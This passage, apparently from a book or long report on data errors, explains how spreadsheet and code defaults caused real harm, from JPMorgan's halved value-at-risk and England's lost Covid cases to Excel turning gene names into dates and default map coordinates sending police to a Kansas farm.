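Suppose a rate rose from 100 to 110. The spreadsheet should have divided the difference, 10, by the average, 105, to get a change of 9.5%. Instead it divided by the sum, 210, and got 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change. If a portfolio's losses are proportional to these changes, its value-at-risk is halved too. Nothing in the output would look strange, since 4.8% is as believable a movement as 9.5%.

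The published figures appear to fit a formula that halved the result. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the bank first reported a value-at-risk of $67 million for the office in the first quarter of 2012. After the losses became clear, it went back to its old model and restated the figure as $129 million, so the new model's figure was 52% of the old model's. The formula may not explain the whole difference, because the two models differed in other ways. When the bank recalculated the first quarter of 2011 with the new model, it got $60 million, the same as with the old one. If the faulty formula had been the only difference, that figure should have halved as well.

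Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the task force blamed part of the loss on this error. The error seems unlikely to have caused a large part of it, because a value-at-risk figure does harm only indirectly, such as when people take bigger positions because the risk seems low. In Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012), David Hendler, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, suggested that the new model may have led traders to believe they could take more risk, and that the return to the old model revealed how much they had taken. No document here shows a trade that depended on the figure.

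There are better explanations for JP Morgan's loss. According to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, the task force mainly attributed it to management failures and a misguided plan to reduce the Chief Investment Office's risk-weighted assets while keeping the office profitable. Risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank must hold. Managers also misjudged the problem. CERF, an economic forecasting centre at California Lutheran University, notes that by mid-April 2012 the bank's leaders knew about the positions but still considered them manageable. Risk reports at that time gave a worst-case loss of a few hundred million dollars.

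Even a correct formula would not have predicted the loss. The loss reached $6.2 billion, about 48 times the restated value-at-risk of $129 million, though the comparison is rough because value-at-risk describes a single day and the bank lost the money over months. But a risk limit of either size would have given little indication of the risk in a position so large that the bank could not sell it without moving the market against itself.

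The error had a clearer effect on what the bank told investors. Its results announcement of 13 April 2012 gave the $67 million figure and did not disclose the change of model. That figure suggested the office's risk had changed little in a year, when the old method would have shown it roughly doubling, from $60 million to $129 million. The consequences for the bank came from the whole affair, not just the error. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to US regulators, lists the replacement of the office's senior managers, the maximum recovery of pay from those most directly involved, and agreements with two regulators to fix the bank's controls. The board cut the pay of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, from $23 million to $11.5 million.

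The simplest check is to try the formula on numbers with a known answer. Anyone who entered 100 and 110 and got 4.8% would have seen the problem, since the change is about 10%. Comparing the new model's output with the old one's would have been less reliable, because the two agreed on the figures for early 2011. According to Dear Analyst, the bank found the error only after it had made its decision on the model.

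### Missing coronavirus cases in England

In autumn 2020, laboratories in England sent positive coronavirus test results to Public Health England, a government agency, which passed the cases to contact tracers. The tracers phoned each person, asked whom they had met, and told those contacts to stay at home.

Part of this pipeline used an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. The newer format, which Excel has used since 2007, holds 1,048,576. Each case took up several rows, so a file could hold far fewer than 65,536 cases. At 40 rows per case, for example, it would be full after 1,638. The rows beyond the limit were left out of the file and the rest of the pipeline ran without them, so records were dropped on a national scale.

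Between 25 September and 2 October the pipeline lost 15,841 cases this way, between 15% and 20% of all cases in England in that period. Staff discovered the problem on 3 October. Those infected had received their test results as usual, but nobody had traced their contacts, who went on working, travelling and visiting others for days longer than they should have.

Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, estimated the harm by comparing areas that lost many of their cases with areas that lost few. Comparing infections before and after the error would not have been enough, because the epidemic was growing anyway. If chance determined which areas lost more cases, the areas that lost few show roughly what would have happened in the others if tracing had worked. Infections and deaths rose sharply in the harder-hit areas in the following weeks. From the difference, they calculated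 that the error led to more than 125,000 extra infections and over 1,500 extra deaths.

The error may have hit areas where the epidemic was already getting worse, because laboratories with the most positive results would fill their files first. Fetzer and Graeber therefore compared only areas whose earlier infections and deaths had followed similar trends, and they also tried many other statistical models. Testing later went up in the areas hit harder by the error, which could also explain why more infections were found there. But the share of tests that came back positive rose too, which more testing alone would not usually produce.

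An extra 125,000 infections from about 16,000 delayed cases is roughly eight per case, but far fewer initial infections could lead to that total. If each infected person infects 1.3 others and each round takes five days, one extra infection grows to about 13 in 25 days, counting the first. At that rate, about two extra infections at the start for every three delayed cases would be enough to produce the estimate.

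The size of the estimate still depends heavily on the method. *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Johns Hopkins University's assessment of the study in the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, gives 125,000 extra infections as the cautious end of the range. That would be more than 23% of all reported infections in England up to 1 November, and the extra deaths would be 31% of the total. Another of the study's estimates, 25 extra infections per delayed case, would bring the number to nearly 400,000. In a later journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, proper tracing was associated with 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks than delayed tracing.

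*Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review, rated the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive. Twelve of its 13 studies were computer models, which cannot show that a measure worked. The other was a natural experiment on a failure of the tracing system, almost certainly the English one. The reviewers rated its quality as high but recorded its result as not suggesting a benefit, which is hard to reconcile with Fetzer and Graeber's findings. The safest reading is that the delay caused a substantial number of infections and some deaths, and that 125,000 is one careful estimate of the infections, which cannot be counted directly.

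Comparing two totals would have caught the error on the first day. If laboratories had reported 7,000 positive tests and the tracing system had received 5,500, someone would have had a reason to look for the other 1,500. This check needs no knowledge of file formats and works whatever the cause of the loss.

### A wrong date in Norway and a shifted row in California

Two recent cases on the list that Thorne and Collins analysed show how small the slip can be. In January 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests about $1.5 trillion, announced that it had lost about $92 million because someone had entered one date incorrectly. The date was used to calculate the fund's benchmark, the reference portfolio that its managers have to follow. In 2026 a single row shifted in the Excel file for distributing California's education funds, and Sutter County got about $105 million when its share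 was only $25 million. The county noticed the error and returned the extra $80 million. In Norway, a second person could have checked the date against the official calendar. Checking whether the fund's total looked reasonable would not have caught the error, because the loss was only 0.006% of the fund. In California, comparing each county's payment with the previous year's would probably have been enough.

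### What separates harmful errors from harmless ones?

Similar mistakes can do very different amounts of harm. The table pairs incidents that involve the same kind of slip.

| Slip | Lasting harm | Little lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong value | Norway's fund: a mistyped date cost $92 million | Fidelity, 1995: a missing minus sign turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain, and the investment firm withdrew a dividend estimate |
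| Data in the wrong row | TransAlta, 2003: a pasting mistake misaligned a power company's bids for contracts and cost $24 million | Sutter County, 2026: a shifted row sent $80 million too much, and the county returned it |
| Missing records | Public Health England, 2020: 15,841 cases reached contact tracers late | Putney, 2024: officials announced a UK election count that lacked 6,558 votes, then corrected it |

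In the top two rows, the error involving far more money did much less harm. Fidelity's mistake changed the estimated distribution by about $2.6 billion, but the fund could retract the estimate by writing to its shareholders. TransAlta's bids were binding, so once the company had submitted them, correcting the spreadsheet could not undo the pasting mistake.

Thorne and Collins conclude from cases like these that an error's harm depends mostly on the spreadsheet's "criticality", meaning the importance of the decisions that rest on it, and less on its size or complexity. Their worst cases often involved ordinary files used to set a tax rate, count votes, pay staff or specify a hospital's ventilation. In Gallatin County, Montana, an unnoticed error led taxpayers to overpay $8.5 million, and the county had to cut its fire department's budget to correct it. Thorne and Collins therefore recommend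 that organisations check a small spreadsheet used to make a binding decision more carefully than a large one that has little influence on decisions.

The argument is fairly convincing, but the evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. The list leaves out errors that nobody reported, so it cannot show how many errors in equally important spreadsheets did no harm. It is also easy to call a spreadsheet critical after it has caused a disaster. Thorne and Collins offer a contrast in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, where a spreadsheet error in 2015 hid about $330,000 of revenue. But that spreadsheet was part of the county's budget, so it was critical too. The county was lucky that correcting the mistake produced money instead of a bill.

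The cases suggest that, besides the importance of the decision, it matters whether people can reverse it and how long the error lasts before anyone finds it. Sutter County could send the money back, but contact tracers could not go back and call people a week earlier. When the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com paid a customer A$10.5 million instead of a small refund, seven months passed before anyone noticed, because nobody had compared the payment with the refund due. In Edinburgh, a mistake in the design spreadsheet for a children's hospital went unnoticed for eight years. The finished building was unsafe to open and needed £16 million of further work, whereas correcting the spreadsheet in the first week would have cost almost nothing.

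The harm an error does depends partly on its type, because some types are easier to notice than others. An extra $80 million in a bank account attracts attention, but missing rows do not, since the remaining rows look as they should. Nobody has a reason to complain about an understated risk either. In the JPMorgan case, the people who saw the number had been trying to make the office's risk look smaller for regulatory purposes, so they welcomed a low figure.

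An organisation also cannot always tell in advance which spreadsheets will become critical. The row limit in Public Health England's pipeline did no harm until infections rose in September 2020, when the same file lost thousands of cases in a week. In Hobart, Australia, experienced staff knew that the spreadsheet of starting positions for a horse race needed a manual correction. After they left, the 2026 Hobart Cup started in the wrong place and was about 37 metres short. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet began as the working file for a short conference paper, and no rule about critical spreadsheets would have singled it out in 2010. It became important when politicians began to quote its result, but the file was on the authors' computers, where the people quoting it could not check it.

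## Why do spreadsheets turn gene names into dates, and has it stopped?

Reinhart and Rogoff's short range and JPMorgan's faulty divisor were mistakes that somebody typed. Excel can also introduce an error into a file when a user only opens it. The best-known example comes from genetics. Every human gene has a short symbol, such as SEPT2 for septin 2, and some of these symbols look like dates. Excel can turn them into dates without warning, which is called a silent type conversion.

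### How SEPT2 becomes 42615

The conversion happens in a few steps:

1. A laboratory program writes a plain text file with the symbol SEPT2 in its gene column.
2. A researcher opens the file in Excel. Plain text carries no information about what kind of data a column holds, so Excel decides cell by cell. SEPT2 looks like a month followed by a day, so Excel treats it as 2 September. Office Watch's *Avoid Date and Number Mistakes with better data conversion in Excel 365/2024* notes that Excel also adds the current year.
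3. Excel stores dates as day counts. In 2016 the cell would hold the number 42615, along with a format that displays it as "2-Sep". The text SEPT2 is gone.
4. The researcher saves the sheet as a text file, and Excel writes what the cell displays, "2-Sep". If somebody has changed the column's format to "number" or "text", perhaps hoping to get the name back, the cell shows 42615 and that number goes into the file.

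Any program that later searches the file for SEPT2 won't find it. The number that replaces it depends on the year the researcher opened the file, so SEPT2 becomes 42615 in 2016 but 42980 in 2017.

Excel also misreads identifiers that look like numbers in scientific notation, where E means "times ten to the power of". The Japanese research institute RIKEN gave its clones (copied DNA fragments) codes such as 2310009E13. The first digits identify a plastic plate of small wells, and E13 is the well in row E, column 13. Excel reads the code as 2310009 × 10¹³ and displays 2.31E+19. The result appears as 2.31E+13 in the two main papers on the subject, apparently a mistake, since moving the decimal point six places adds six to the exponent.

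Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues first described how Excel turns gene names into dates and clone identifiers into numbers in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004). They were testing two programs for analysing gene data when some gene names kept coming back as "unknown". They traced the problem to Excel and listed 30 gene names that it converted to dates. More than 2,000 of RIKEN's 60,770 clone identifiers, about 3%, were at risk of becoming numbers. Any laboratory that names its clones only by plate and well has the same problem with row E, which makes up an eighth of a standard 96-well plate.

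The error had already reached public databases. A 2002 screenshot of LocusLink, a carefully curated gene database, shows a date in place of a gene name. LocusLink had taken the entry from a map of matching human and mouse genes, which still had an error of this kind a year later.

### Why the names are often lost

Most dates that Excel creates from human gene names can be traced back to a single gene. *Gene Updater* (Koh, Ooi and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 human gene names that Excel commonly converts. These produce 26 different dates, 24 of which match only one gene. Zeeberg and colleagues therefore overstated the problem for dates when they wrote that nobody can recover the original names.

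The exceptions are 1 March and 2 March, because each can stand for two genes. "1-Mar" can be MARCH1, which helps cells label proteins for disposal, or MARC1, an enzyme in mitochondria. "2-Mar" can be MARCH2 or MARC2. If a list has two rows labelled "1-Mar", the researcher knows that both genes are there but can't tell which measurements belong to which. Another column, such as a description or a database number, can identify the gene. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, found 987 files with converted names, of which 166 had nothing else that identified the genes.

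A day count can point to the wrong gene because Excel has two date systems. The usual one starts in 1900, and the other, once the default on Macs, starts in 1904. The same date has a count 1,462 lower in the 1904 system, a difference of four years and one day. In a 1904 workbook, SEPT2 typed in 2016 becomes 41153. If someone exports that number and decodes it with the usual system, they get 1 September 2012, which suggests SEPT1.

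Gene names can turn into different dates under different language settings. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found AGO2 turned into 2 August, probably because "ago" is short for August in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. They also found the protein name jun-1 turned into 31 May, apparently because the software subtracted one day from 1 June. In one article, the cells that should have held the SEPT genes contained August dates, so a rule that turns September dates back into SEPT genes would have missed them all.

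Identifiers converted to scientific notation are much harder to recover. If a file contains only the text 2.31E+19, the original clone identifier could be any of 10,000 seven-digit codes, from 2305000 to 2314999, followed by E13.

### How many papers have the error?

Ziemann and colleagues made the first large count of these errors. They downloaded 35,175 Excel files that accompanied articles in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Their program treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five gene symbols, then searched the whole column for dates and numbers in scientific notation. They opened every flagged file and removed ten false alarms.

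Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6%) had converted names. The affected files contained 23,861 converted names, about 24 per file. The rate was 13.8% even in *BMC Bioinformatics*, which had published the 2004 warning. In a public archive of gene data, 228 of 574 Excel files with gene lists had the error.

Five years later, Abeysooriya and colleagues, a team that included Ziemann, repeated the count with open-access articles from 2014 to 2020. Of 166,139 genomics articles, 11,117 had gene lists in Excel. The team checked the flagged files by hand and confirmed converted gene names in 3,436 of the 11,117 articles (30.9%). Koh and colleagues did a much smaller count of files published in June 2022.

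| | Ziemann and colleagues | Abeysooriya and colleagues | Koh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2005–2015 | 2014–2020 | June 2022 |
| Source | 18 journals | Open-access genomics articles | 11 journals |
| Had gene lists | 3,597 papers | 11,117 articles | 81 files |
| Had converted names | 704 | 3,436 | 28 |
| Share | 19.6% | 30.9% | 34.6% |

Each percentage is a share of papers or files with gene lists, not of all genetics papers. The two larger counts are probably too low for the journals they cover, because the programs that produced them searched only vertical lists.

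### Did the problem get worse after 2016?

The newer program checked for day counts such as 42615 and the 2016 one did not, so the rise from 19.6% to 30.9% does not show that researchers became more careless. In a sample of 2,160 affected files, 340 (15.7%) had five-digit numbers where gene names should have been. Converted back into dates, the numbers in 86% of these files fell in March and September, the months of the MARCH and SEPT genes. If the numbers had been unrelated to gene names, only about a sixth would have fallen in those two months.

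Abeysooriya and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the improved program and a wider choice of journals. But the choice of journals seems to have made little difference, because the rate was higher in the second study for all ten journals that appear in both studies' published tables.

| Journal | 2005–2015 | 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE* | 17.1% | 25.8% |
| *BMC Genomics* | 19.7% | 25.2% |
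| *Nucleic Acids Research* | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| *Nature* | 31.1% | 44.1% |
| All ten together | 19.2% | 28.2% |

If the newer program had missed every file with day counts, the rate for these ten journals would have been about 24%, so better detection explains roughly half of the rise. The rest may be because only the first study covered papers from before 2014, or because later papers included more and longer gene lists.

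Within the second study, the rate stayed between 28% and 33% every year, with no trend. Members of the team wrote in The Conversation that the problem was "actually getting worse", but only the number of affected papers grew, from 282 in 2014 to 698 in 2020, because more papers came with gene lists. The 2016 study attracted a lot of attention but did not visibly change the rate.

Highly regarded journals had higher error rates than others, with 52.7% of the relevant papers affected in *Cell* and 44.1% in *Nature*. The researchers think this is because papers in these journals include more and larger gene lists, which create more chances for error, but they did not test this.

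### Renaming the genes

Researchers could always avoid the conversion by formatting a column as text before pasting data into it. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the names of human genes, tried for years to publicise such settings. According to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), the committee concluded that it could never reach everyone who lists genes in Excel. It then learned from a project on genetics in medical care how common the errors were in clinics.

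The committee decided to rename the genes. Researchers who worked on them had mixed views at first, and several rounds of consultation followed. During 2019 the committee made four kinds of change, which it announced in August 2020:

- MARCH genes became MARCHF genes, so MARCH1 is now MARCHF1.
- MARC1 and MARC2 became MTARC1 and MTARC2.
- SEPT genes became SEPTIN genes, so SEPT2 is now SEPTIN2.
- DEC1 became DELEC1.

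Bruford, Braschi and colleagues put the number of renamed genes at 27 in *The importance of being the HGNC* (2022). The decision to rename them was in tension with the committee's new policy, announced in the same guidelines, of changing gene symbols as little as possible. Some scientists asked why geneticists had to give way to a software company. Elspeth Bruford, the committee's coordinator, told The Verge that Microsoft had little reason to change a widely used feature for such a small group of users.

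The new names solve the problem for new human data, but they don't repair old files. A lookup for SEPTIN2 also fails in a file that still has SEPT2 unless the software links the two names. Outdated gene symbols of all kinds are still common. *PhenotypeToGeneDownloaderR* (2026), a program that collects genes linked to a disease or trait from several databases, matched 4.9% of its valid symbols only through a list of old names and synonyms. The share ranged from 1.7% for body mass index to 12.7% for cholesterol-lowering medication.

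Excel also turns gene names from other species into dates. Abeysooriya and colleagues put the gene names of many animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms into Excel, which turned 1,544 of the names into dates. Committees had changed the mouse and rat names by then, but not those of zebrafish or fruit flies.

### Microsoft's setting

Microsoft eventually changed Excel. The 2022 test version described in Microsoft's *Control data conversions in Excel* let users switch off some conversions, but not the one that produces dates. In October 2023, *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* (Fifadra, 2023) announced a version that also covered dates. Users can now stop Excel from removing leading zeros, shortening long numbers, reading E as scientific notation and turning strings such as MARCH1 into dates. They can also have Excel warn them before it converts anything in a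 text file.

The setting helps only people who know about it, because all the conversions are still on by default, as Office Watch points out. It applies to the user's copy of Excel, so gene names in a file that one researcher has protected can still be converted on a colleague's computer. According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, values with a space or hyphen, such as JAN-1, may still become dates, and the protein name Oct-4 has that form. The setting also did not work while a macro, a small program inside a workbook, was running, at least when Microsoft announced it.

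Several users commented below the announcement that Excel still converted their data with every option switched off. They did not publish tests, and some complained about long numbers that Excel stores in full but displays in scientific notation.

Switching to another spreadsheet program is not a reliable solution, because other programs' behaviour changes too. In 2016 Ziemann and colleagues reported that Google Sheets left gene names unchanged and that LibreOffice, a free office package, converted them. In the 2021 tests, Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice did not.

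### Finding and repairing converted names

The quickest check is to sort the gene column, which moves dates and numbers to the top. The 2004 paper included a short script that searches a file for the same patterns, and later tools also attempt repairs. Mallona and Peinado (2017) offered a website, *Truke*, that allows for the user's language settings. *HGNChelper*, an add-on for the programming language R, corrects outdated symbols as well as converted ones. Gene Updater changes dates to the new gene names and asks the user to choose the gene if the date is 1 March or 2 March. It could repair 22 of the 28 June 2022 files with errors. The other six had March dates and no description of the genes.

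A rule for removing damaged gene names can also delete real ones. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI-designed genetic changes for danger, uses a list of cancer genes exported from a database. The export still contained 18 symbols that Excel had turned into dates, such as 1-MAR. Its developers removed them and warn that a loosely written search for damaged names would also have deleted DECR1, a real gene whose name starts with DEC.

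### Has it stopped?

Spreadsheets were still turning gene names into dates in June 2022, almost two years after the committee announced the new names. Of the 81 files from that month, 28 (34.6%) had errors, but this rate is too uncertain to compare with earlier ones because the sample is small and one journal, *Nature Communications*, supplied 18 of the 28. Koh and colleagues also cite scans that were finding about 50 to 100 affected articles a month, compared with an average of 58 a month in 2020.

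No published study seems to have measured the rate since October 2023, when the date setting became generally available. The rate will probably fall somewhat in new human data as the new names spread, but old files will keep supplying converted names, as the cancer-gene export shows.

### Does it matter?

The usual objection is that the errors affect only about 30 of the roughly 44,000 genes in the human genome, less than 0.1%, so losing them is unlikely to overturn a study's conclusions. This is probably right for most studies that look for broad patterns across thousands of genes. None of the studies that counted these errors tested whether they had changed any paper's findings.

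However, many of the missing genes are related. Thirteen belong to the septin family, which helps cells divide, and eleven to the MARCH family. Researchers often compare their gene lists with databases of biological pathways to see which processes are active. Koh and colleagues found that the convertible genes cluster in pathways for cell division, protein disposal and a few other processes. A study of one of those processes could therefore lose a large share of the relevant genes. Koh and colleagues did not show that this had happened in any published work.

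The scientists who counted the gene-name errors write in The Conversation that if converted names can get past peer review, other errors may go unnoticed among the thousands of values in the same files. They give the example of a sample sheet in which every label had shifted by one position. The mistake completely changed the results, which researchers were using to justify the choice of drugs for patients in a clinical trial.

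This is a good argument about checking, since any reviewer who had sorted the gene column would have seen the dates, but it is weaker evidence about how many other errors there are. Excel converts gene names automatically, so even a careful researcher can publish a converted name, while mixing up samples takes a human mistake. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically measured the different kinds of spreadsheet error in biomedical research.

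Silent conversion also affects data other than gene names. Excel keeps only 15 digits of a long number, so it changes the final digit of a 16-digit card number to zero. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* warns of the same risk for the long codes that identify blood samples in laboratories. Two samples whose codes differ only in the last digits can end up with the same code.

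### Scripts convert data too

Abeysooriya and colleagues recommend replacing spreadsheets with scripts in Python or R, where gene names do not turn into dates. This is true of the standard tools for reading text files, because pandas and R's basic file reader normally choose one type for a whole column, while Excel chooses a type for each cell. A column containing SEPT2 stays text because it also contains names like TP53, which can't be read as dates or numbers.

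Choosing a type for the whole column causes different errors. The documentation for pandas and R describes these defaults:

| In the file | What the script gets | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| NA | A missing value | pandas and R, in almost any column |
| 02139 | 2139 | pandas and R, if every value in the column looks like a number |
| 2310009E13 | 2.310009 × 10¹⁹ | pandas and R, if every value in the column looks like a number |
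| 71 | 71.0 | pandas, if another cell in a column of whole numbers is blank |
| F | FALSE | R, if the column contains only F and T |

NA is also the international two-letter code for Namibia. A pandas script that adds up trade by country code drops Namibia, as the script in the orders example dropped North America. A grand total of the same column still includes Namibia, so comparing it with the sum of the country totals would reveal the gap. Setting `keep_default_na=False` prevents the error. Reading the column as text is a separate setting that preserves leading zeros but does not stop pandas from dropping Namibia. The documentation advises using both settings.

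As with dates in Excel, saving the file makes the damage permanent. When pandas writes the table to a new text file, it leaves missing values blank by default, so the letters NA disappear. R writes missing values as NA, which restores Namibia's code but also assigns it to every row whose country was really unknown. Systems that fill such gaps with a default value cause other errors.

Losing leading zeros can make records disappear later in the analysis. For example, pandas reads the Massachusetts postcode 02139 as the number 2139. Joining that column to one that stores postcodes as text raises an error. Converting the numbers back to text removes the error but produces "2139", which does not match "02139", so an inner join drops those rows without a warning.

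Dates can also go wrong in code. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of whether medical papers used more dashes after chatbots appeared, was meant to divide papers at 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. By default, its script dated every paper to January of its publication year. Papers from December 2022 therefore counted as older than ChatGPT, and the dividing line was in effect the end of the year. The error came to light only when the researchers prepared their figures, after they had locked the analysis code to prevent later changes. They corrected it before publication, and the main result stayed the same.

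A script's settings are written down, so a reader can see whether the code loads postcodes as text, and a correction applies every time the script runs. An Excel file does not show whether the person who last opened it had switched the conversions off. But a script protects data only from the moment it reads the file. If a colleague has already opened and saved the gene list in Excel, the script will load "2-Sep" instead of the gene's name.

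## How do default values and wrong codes create places, people and trade that do not exist?

When pandas reads a blank cell, it marks the value as missing. But many other systems have to return something for every request, so they replace "unknown" with a specific false answer, often a default value. People who read it later see an ordinary address, date or country, and some act on it.

Wrong codes also create false records. If someone enters the code for the wrong place, a real event is recorded in a place where it never happened.

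### A lookup that always returns something

Suppose a firm records its shipments by two-letter country code and uses a spreadsheet to look up each country's name. Its list of codes leaves out territories, so it has no entry for NF, which is Norfolk Island, an Australian territory in the South Pacific. This is the relevant part of the list:

| Row | Code | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | MZ | Mozambique |
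| 3 | NA | Namibia |
| 4 | NE | Niger |
| 5 | NG | Nigeria |
| 6 | NI | Nicaragua |

The formula `=VLOOKUP("NF",A2:B6,2)` tells Excel to find NF in the first column and return the name beside it. It returns Niger.

VLOOKUP has an optional fourth setting that controls whether the match must be exact. If the formula omits it, Excel uses an approximate match, which in a sorted list is the last entry that does not come after the one it is looking for. NF falls between NE and NG, so Excel matches it to NE. With the setting on exact, `=VLOOKUP("NF",A2:B6,2,FALSE)` returns the error #N/A.

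Approximate matching makes sense for numbers that fall into bands. If a tax table has bands starting at $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000, someone who earns $47,000 belongs in the $40,000 band. Country codes have no such bands. Norfolk Island comes between Niger and Nigeria only in the alphabetical order of their codes.

The mistake is easy to miss in testing because every code on the sorted list returns the right country, and only missing codes go wrong. With the full list, a clerk who types ZZ for "unknown" gets Zimbabwe, whose code comes last alphabetically. Excel's newer function, XLOOKUP, matches exactly by default, but many older workbooks still use VLOOKUP.

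Even an exact-match lookup can produce a false value if somebody hides its errors. A single #N/A in a column makes the column's total #N/A too, so people often wrap the lookup in another function, as in `=IFERROR(VLOOKUP(...),0)`, which replaces any error with zero. If two products cost $10 and $12 and the price of a third is unknown, the average should be $11, but counting the unknown price as zero makes it $7.33.

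### The crime hotspot outside the newspaper's office

In 2006 the Los Angeles Police Department launched a public crime map. Its software converted written addresses into coordinates, a process called geocoding. When it could not interpret an address, such as the intersection of Paloma Street and Adams Boulevard, it placed the crime at a default point for the city, near 1st and Spring streets.

That point was directly in front of the Los Angeles Times building, and the paper's reporters found the problem while building their own crime site. According to the paper's article *Highest crime rate in L.A.?*, the police map placed 1,380 crimes there between October 2008 and March 2009, or 4% of all the crimes on the map. This made a fairly safe block look like the most dangerous place in the city. The crimes were real but had happened elsewhere, in neighbourhoods that therefore looked safer than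 they were.

Nobody at the police department had noticed in three years. The map showed only seven days at a time, which hid the pile-up. When a resident told one officer that he could not find a crime committed against him, the officer assumed it had expired from the map. EveryBlock, a website that collected local data, copied the police figures and consistently ranked the surrounding postcode as the city's most dangerous. Its founder said the data had passed a "human sniff test" before publication.

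The software also misplaced crimes without sending them to the default point. It moved hundreds of crimes in South Los Angeles dozens of blocks north. Leaving the "W." out of "W. 68th St." can put a point in another neighbourhood or even another city. These mistakes resemble the Niger lookup more than the default-point errors do, because the software returned a near match for the address it had. They are also harder to find, because they do not collect in one spot.

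The geocoding contractor changed the default in spring 2009. Crimes that the software could not place now got a latitude and longitude of zero, a point in the Atlantic about 7,800 miles from Los Angeles. This removed the false hotspot, but the crimes disappeared from maps of Los Angeles instead of returning to their own neighbourhoods.

Three months later the newspaper found a much larger gap when Welsh and Smith (2009), in *LAPD's public database omits nearly 40% of this year's crimes*, compared the map with the department's official totals. The department had counted more than 52,000 serious crimes since January, but the map's database held fewer than 33,000. According to LAist's *Times Investigation Finds 40% of Crimes Not Reported on LAPD Crime Map*, the missing crimes included 26 homicides and 137 rapes.

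The new default cannot have been the main cause of this loss. The software was failing to place 1,380 crimes in six months, or about 230 a month. At that rate, it would have failed to place about 1,250 between 1 January and 13 June, the period that the comparison covered. That is some 7% of the 19,000 missing crimes.

The map also seems to have been missing crimes before the fix. If 1,380 crimes were 4% of those on the map, it held about 34,500 for the six months to March, or roughly 5,800 a month. The official total for 2009 averages about 9,600 a month. Unless crime rose suddenly or the two counts cover different kinds of crime, the map was already missing thousands of crimes a month. Welsh and Smith also date the omissions to at least six months before July, well before the new default.

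The cause of the loss is less clear. Dempsey reports in *Crime Mapping and the Los Angeles Police* that the geocoding contractor blamed an "inadvertent programming error", which it said it had fixed. But the police department also added about 20,000 crimes to the data it was supplying to the newspaper, which suggests that its own files had been incomplete. The officer in charge of the site declined to say whether the crimes had gone missing at the contractor or the department. By October 2010 the department was sending visitors to the newspaper's map instead of its own.

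### Null Island

The contractor's new default was the point where the equator meets the prime meridian, which Steve Pellegrin, an analyst at the software company Tableau, began calling "Null Island" in 2008. There is no land there, only a weather buoy, but databases place restaurants, houses for sale, photographs and jogging routes at that spot. Juhász and Mooney (2022), in *I think I Discovered a Military Base*, explain how such records end up there.

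Many geocoding services used to return the coordinates 0,0 instead of an error when they couldn't find an address. Blank cells can also turn into zeros, which puts records at the same point. Most web maps run on JavaScript, which has two common ways to turn text into a number, and they handle unusual input differently.

| Text in the file | Result of `parseFloat()` | Result of `Number()` |
|---|---|---|
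| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (blank) | not a number | 0 |
| 0asd | 0 | not a number |

If a shop's latitude and longitude are blank, `Number()` silently converts them to zero, which places the shop in the Gulf of Guinea. Switching to `parseFloat()` would fix the blanks, but it would turn a mistyped entry such as "0asd" into zero.

Zero is a bad default for most kinds of data because it is also a legitimate value, such as a temperature, balance or latitude of zero. It does less harm in map coordinates, because few genuine records belong at the point in the sea where latitude and longitude are both zero. In 2011 Natural Earth, a free and widely used set of map data, added Null Island there, a "troubleshooting country" of one square metre that should never appear on a printed map. An analyst who groups records by country then finds the failed ones together under a label that identifies the error.

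### A farm with 600 million internet addresses

A default point on land can harm the people who live there. The Massachusetts company MaxMind sells a database that estimates the locations of IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. For some addresses the company knows the town or neighbourhood, and for others it knows only the country. The database still supplied coordinates for the second group, and for the United States these were 38.0000, −97.0000.

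The point MaxMind had picked, near the middle of the country, was in the front yard of a Kansas farmhouse. The Week's *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell* reports that 5,000 companies relied on the database and that more than 600 million internet addresses were assigned to that point. When a scammer, a thief or someone in danger used one of those addresses, a search of the database led to the farm.

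A family began renting the house in May 2011, and in their first week two sheriff's deputies came looking for a stolen truck. According to the lawsuit described in Splinter's *Kansas couple who live in a 'digital hell' sue mapping company MaxMind*, police and other officials kept coming for five years, looking for runaway children, missing people and evidence of computer fraud. Strangers accused the family of hacking, identity theft and stealing bitcoin. Nobody in the house knew why until the journalist Kashmir Hill traced the cause in 2016 with a security researcher's help.

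The company's co-founder told Hill it had not occurred to them that people would use the database to find individual households. The format of the data encouraged that use. Four decimal places of latitude correspond to about 11 metres on the ground, so "somewhere in the United States" looked as precise as a street address. Coordinates accurate to a neighbourhood looked the same as coordinates accurate only to a continent. A further column giving the margin of error would have distinguished them, if customers had read it.

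After Hill's story, MaxMind moved the default to the middle of a nearby lake, where nobody lives. The new location is still wrong for nearly all of the 600 million addresses.

### The 150-year-olds in Social Security's records

On 11 February 2025 Elon Musk, then advising President Trump on cutting federal spending, announced that there were people aged 150 in the records of Social Security, the US public pension system. Some days later Musk posted a table of everyone in the database with the "death field set to FALSE". Trump said at a press briefing that "millions and millions" of people over 100 were receiving benefits. Thompson (2025), in *1875 Social Security rumor*, transcribed the table, and these are its rounded figures for the oldest groups:

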